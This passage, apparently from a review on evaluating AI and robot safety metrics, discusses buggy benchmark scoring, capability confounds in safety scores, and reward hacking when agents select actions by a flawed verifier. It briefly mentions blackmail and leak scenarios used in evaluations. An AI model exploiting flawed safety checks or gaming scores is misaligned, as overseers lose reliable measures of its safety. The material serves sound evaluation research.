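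The stability of the average scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main runs had no injected errors and robustness is 1 by definition in such runs. An attempt without a violation therefore scores 0.8 × completion + 0.2, and changing the weights only rescales the completion scores. If no model had broken a safety rule, reweighting could not have altered the ranking by average score.

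Pass^3 changed more because the pass mark stayed at 0.75. With the original weights, an attempt needs a completion score of at least about 0.69 to pass. With equal weights it needs only 0.5, and with all the weight on completion it needs 0.75. The check shows how the rankings change when passing gets easier or harder, but not whether they depend on the balance between completing tasks and recovering from errors. It also doesn't test the severity of the gate. Ye and colleagues record the type of each violation, so others could apply a graded penalty without running the agents again.

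### Comparing frontiers instead of single points

Papers often compare one tuned policy per method, which can't separate a better method from a more cautious setting. Suppose two methods each have three settings, with these operating points (mean, then CVaR at 0.1):

| Setting | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 16, −20 | 15, −15 |
| Middle | 15, −3 | 14, −6 |
| Cautious | 12, 12 | 11, 8 |

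If a paper reports only the bold version of X and the cautious version of Y, readers will see a trade-off between return and safety. The full table shows that X is the better method, because for each of Y's policies, X has at least one that dominates it. Comparing tail risk at equal return would also show this, if the evaluator had run both methods at several settings.

*SHAPO* (2026), which modifies existing algorithms to explore more safely, compares frontiers in this way. It varies the starting value of λ, the weight on cost in Lagrangian methods, and reports a better frontier of return and cost in every setting it tests. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also traces such frontiers and finds that performance is highly sensitive to λ. A comparison at a single value could therefore reflect how well the researchers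 tuned each method.

Changing a setting doesn't always produce a usable frontier. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a Lagrangian baseline on a simulated driving task with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget only increased the violation, so the sweep gave no usable frontier. With one training run per budget, the experiment can't show whether this result was typical of the method or bad luck.

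Trying more settings can enlarge a method's frontier but never shrink it, so the evaluator should try the same number of settings for each method. The evaluator should also measure the final frontier on fresh episodes.

### Showing uncertainty in both numbers

Plots of return against risk usually show uncertainty as a cross, with a separate error bar for each number. This can be misleading because the two errors are often related. Agent A's estimated mean and CVaR move together, so with up to ten falls in 100 episodes, every possible pair of estimates lies on one straight line. A cross suggests that A could have a mean of 12 and a CVaR of 20, which is impossible.

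A better method is to resample the test episodes many times, calculate return and tail risk from each resample, and plot each pair as a point. If the points form a rough oval, an ellipse can summarise them. An ellipse that covers both true values with 95% confidence extends about 2.45 standard errors from the centre along each axis, compared with 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval on a single value.

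The cloud also shows how certain a Pareto comparison is. Suppose A falls 4 times in 100 episodes and B returns 12 every time. In about 94% of resamples, A has the better mean and B has the better CVaR. B dominates A in about 5%, and A dominates B in just under 2%. So the evaluator can be fairly confident that choosing between these robots involves a trade-off, even though the standard error of A's CVaR is about 20 points.

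To compare training methods, the evaluator should resample whole training runs first and then the episodes within each run. Otherwise the cloud of resampled estimates will look too small because it leaves out the differences between runs.

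## Errors in the safety measure itself

The ranking rules in the previous section assume that the risk number is correct. That number comes from software that detects bad events, and the software can be wrong. Random errors mostly add noise. Errors that depend on whether the agent completes its task are more serious, because they can cause a safety ranking to order agents by success rate instead, with either the most or the least successful first.

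If an agent succeeds in a fraction s of its episodes, then

mean cost = s × (mean cost of a success) + (1 − s) × (mean cost of a failure).

When successful and failed episodes have different average safety costs, the overall mean cost changes with the success rate s, even if the agent is as careful as before. That difference in cost between successes and failures can be real, since a robot that never reaches the stairs can't fall down them, or it can come from a bug in the scoring code.

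### Low cost from doing less

Robot C has no cost because it stays on its charger, which is obvious from its return. An agent that lowers its cost by doing less of its task is harder to spot. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms with a shield, a module that overrides the arm's movements near objects it must not touch. On one task, picking up a tomato, the arm caused 60% less cost with the shield, but its success rate also fell by 61%, from 74% to 29%.

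In another trial, near a stove or candle, a controller that pulled the arm away from the hazard lowered the cost but also cut the success rate from 48% to 8%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the lower cost "reflects failed completion, not safer successful manipulation". The cost figures in cases like these may be accurate, but they are not evidence that the arm did the task more carefully.

### A leaderboard that charged robots for succeeding

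The opposite error is less intuitive. *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 170 simulated tasks for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. For safety tasks, its public leaderboard lists each model's success rate and average cost per episode, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer model.

In July 2026, the benchmark's maintainers rewrote the scoring code and labelled the change a non-breaking bug fix. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) compared the two versions and found that the old one penalized robots for knocking over objects they had never touched.

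Jiang's first test used a robot that never moved. In scenes with a teapot, the old code counted the teapot as fallen in 1,352 of 1,560 trials (87%). It also counted every object in the stationary-obstacle tasks as fallen, in all 1,950 trials. It never made this mistake with the mugs in the moving-obstacle tasks, which appear in separate tasks from the teapots. The new code reported no falls in 5,720 trials.

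The old code compared each object's position with a stored starting position that was wrong. In the moving-obstacle tasks, the simulator put each object at a random angle, stored that angle, and then replaced the whole scene with a fixed one. Teapots therefore seemed to have turned, typically by 38 to 102 degrees depending on the task. A second bug mixed up the order of the four numbers that describe a rotation, which lowered the angle that counted as a fall from about 29 degrees to 11. In the stationary-obstacle tasks, the stored height was about 7 cm too high, and the code treated any drop of more than 5 cm as a fall.

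These mistakes alone would have added a similar penalty to every model. But the old code checked for falls only when the robot completed its task, and it gave a 10-point penalty for each fall. It therefore penalized successful robots for falls that never happened and didn't penalize failing robots even for real falls. The average false penalty per success was about 7 points in the moving-obstacle tasks, and exactly 10 or 20 in the affected stationary-obstacle tasks.

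The results that Cui and colleagues published two months earlier show the same pattern. A model called π0 succeeded at picking up an apple 54% of the time, with an official cost of 5.40. With the shield, it succeeded 82% of the time, with a cost of 8.20. In both cases the cost is ten times the success rate. Cui and colleagues attributed this cost to the starting scene and reported a second figure without it. That correction was sensible, but a cost present at the start would have applied to failed episodes too.

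On a harder task with an onion, the shield cut another model's success rate from 81% to 1%. The robot itself caused close to zero cost with or without the shield, but the official cost fell from 16.33 to 0.27, which looks like a sixtyfold improvement in safety.

### Two models change places on identical episodes

To see whether the fault affected comparisons, Jiang recorded 500 episodes of π0 and 600 of a second model, SmolVLA, on the easiest moving-obstacle tasks, and scored each episode with both versions of the code. π0's cost was 2.44 points higher than SmolVLA's under the old version (95% interval 1.79 to 3.08) but 14.22 points lower under the new one (12.28 to 16.22).

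| | π0, old code | SmolVLA, old code | π0, new code | SmolVLA, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of a success | 7.1 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean cost of a failure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 23.7 |
| Mean cost overall | 6.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

π0 succeeded in 89% of its episodes and SmolVLA in 36%. Under the old code, π0 paid less per success but succeeded far more often, so its total was higher. Without the fall charge, the old gap shrinks to 0.15 points in the other direction, which is within the margin of error.

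Jiang then tested the explanation on the next difficulty level. Before collecting new episodes, Jiang predicted how much three models would pay for falls, using only the false charges from the motionless robot and the number of times each model succeeded. The actual charges were 2% to 7% higher than predicted. (They could not have been more than about 17% higher, because no success could cost more than 20 points in falls, so the test could mainly have failed on the low side.)

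The evidence for the reversal itself is narrower, since the easiest level has only five tasks. If these are treated as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, neither gap is statistically significant. π0 and SmolVLA also swapped places on the next level, but Jiang's forecast for the old code there was barely better than chance, and the audit makes no general claim from the swap.

### Which published results the fault affects

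The leaderboard didn't record which version of the code produced each entry, so Jiang looked for signs of the old version in the numbers. In one group of tasks, about keeping objects in their proper state, the old code included a condition that was always true and added a cost for it only when the model succeeded, so a model's cost on those tasks had to equal ten times its success rate.

Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 fit this pattern. The match doesn't prove that the old code produced them, but all 14 revisions in the old version's history contain the faulty fall check. If the old code produced these entries, their costs on that group of tasks contain no information about safety. When Jiang wrote the audit, the benchmark's installable package still contained the fault, as did 14 of the project's 18 public copies.

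### The new version is not a validated measure either

Jiang warns against treating the new costs as the true safety ranking. In failed episodes, the new code adds cost for falls at the end and for contact at every step, and these episodes last 300 steps, compared with about 100 for successful ones. Nearly all of the 14-point cost gap between π0 and SmolVLA comes from failures. If SmolVLA failed as rarely as π0 and its mean costs per success and per failure stayed the same, its overall cost would be about 2.8 instead of 15.3, compared with 1.1 for π0.

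Some of the new penalties clearly correspond to physical events. In 79% of the SmolVLA episodes that only the new code penalized for contact, an obstacle moved more than 2 cm or tipped by at least 30 degrees, compared with 6% in a comparison set. These figures don't show whether people would call those events unsafe. Jiang had two copies of one language model label short clips as safe or unsafe, but the main test was inconclusive, and two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

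The new fall check may also miss some falls, because it tests only whether an object has tilted by more than 30 degrees. A bottle that slid off a table and landed upright would presumably not count.

### What each remedy can catch

Jiang recommends four practices, and each finds a different kind of error.

The easiest test is to run an agent that does nothing, which requires no trained model. Any harm the code attributes to it is a false alarm, unless the scene changes by itself. The evaluator has to inspect the safety check directly as well as the final cost. The motionless robot never completed a task, so the old code would never have counted a fall against it, and the final cost would have hidden the fault. The test also can't detect missed harm, because a check that never reported a fall would pass. A scripted robot that knocks things over on purpose can test for that.

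Doing nothing can also earn credit for success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Many of the tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the scoring code only checks that the database is unchanged at the end. The retail tasks have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty record passes 5 of 115. Because the empty agent never takes a harmful action, it would dominate the GPT-4o agent on a chart of airline success against harm done.

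Rescoring stored episodes isolates the effect of a code change, because the agent's behaviour is the same under both versions. It can show that the change altered a ranking, but not which version is right. To rescore episodes, Jiang had to replay the recorded actions in the simulator, and accepted a replay only if it matched the original exactly, which required the same type of processor. Storing the result of every safety check at every step would allow many later corrections without a replay.

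Reporting cost separately for successes and failures shows whether cost rises or falls with success, and readers can use the split without access to the code. They still need to know which tasks the successes came from. Under the old code, SmolVLA incurred 10.2 points of cost per success and π0 incurred 7.1. The false charges were concentrated on the two teapot tasks, which accounted for 57% of SmolVLA's successes but only 39% of π0's, so the gap doesn't show that SmolVLA acted less safely when it succeeded.

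Some newer benchmarks separate outcomes in this way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports how often a robot succeeds but breaks a safety rule on the way. On its kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful episodes broke at least one rule. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each run of a coding agent by whether it caused harm and why it ended, so an agent that lacked the skill to finish gets a different label from one that finished safely. The best of the 13 models tested completed only 31% of runs safely. A safety gate would lose this distinction because it combines task completion and safety into one score.

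Recording the version of the scoring code lets people identify which results are affected once someone finds an error, though it won't reveal the error itself. Jiang suggests also recording the simulator version, the starting states and the random seeds. With these records, the maintainers of VLA-Arena could have marked the affected entries on the day they changed the code.

### Do language-model safety scores measure capability?

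Jiang describes the teapot fault as one instance of a wider problem, and cites *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the safety scores of language-model agents partly track general capability. The paper's results are more mixed than Jiang's summary of them.

Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and compared the results with scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. In R-Judge, one of the safety benchmarks, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. Both numbers come from the same answers, so the link with capability depends on the metric.

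R-Judge also fails a version of the do-nothing test. Its headline metric is F1, which combines two quantities: precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

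Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging accuracy over the two kinds of record gives a model that always gives the same answer a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

AgentHarm, another of the four, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. The AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation for good scores, however, because Mistral-Nemo had the lowest GPQA score and was among the worst on AgentHarm.

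Capability had no consistent relationship with safer behaviour outside these benchmarks. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16. A developer who picks a model by one safety score could therefore be selecting for knowledge, incompetence or safer behaviour, depending on the benchmark and the metric.

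### What happens when agents optimise the score

An imperfect safety score may be good enough for comparing agents that have never used it but become misleading once agents optimise it. For example, a robot might consider many possible movements and carry out the one with the best score. The more movements it considers, the more likely it is to find one whose score is wrong.

Suppose that 2% of a delivery robot's candidate routes are dangerous shortcuts that its safety check wrongly passes, and that these routes score highest because they are fast. With one candidate, the robot takes a dangerous shortcut 2% of the time. With five, it takes one whenever at least one is among the candidates, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 75 candidates, the chance is 78%, even though the safety check is just as accurate. Testing the chosen routes on new trips won't reveal the problem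 if the evaluator uses the same check.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A simulated robot generated up to 75 candidate movements at a time. A verifier predicted the result of each movement and scored it on safety and task progress, weighted equally. The researchers added errors to the verifier, such as noise of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, while the robot acted in an accurate simulator. They ran each of 60 tasks ten times per setting.

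In the worst cases, searching over more candidates made the results worse. When the verifier overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 on a set of tasks near people lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised safety violations from 10% to 18%. In a task with a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, while their true score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

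Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they show the effect, and the first one amounts to 6 fewer safe completions out of 50, which could easily be chance. Over all 60 tasks, the flawed verifiers still helped a little:

| | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

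The robot missed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the possible reduction in violations because of the errors. They limited improvement in safety more than in task performance, even though the score weighted the two equally.

A stricter safety rule did not solve the problem, because it relied on the verifier's own predictions and so couldn't remove dangers the verifier failed to predict. The researchers took saved decisions from the runs with position noise and allowed only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this rise may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, since those count only once a larger set includes one that does.

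Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, helped somewhat. With the verifier that underestimated the arm's response, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The best amount of randomness depended on the type of error, so a developer would have to know how the verifier fails before choosing it. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress helped on the tasks near people but made both results worse for one type of error.

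Robot developers will often have to use imperfect scores. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and find that the easier a score is to obtain, the less a high value reveals about the task. Training and search need many scores, so they tend to use those that are easy to obtain. An evaluator can reserve a more laborious check, such as human review of a sample of episodes, for the final comparison and keep it out of training and selection.
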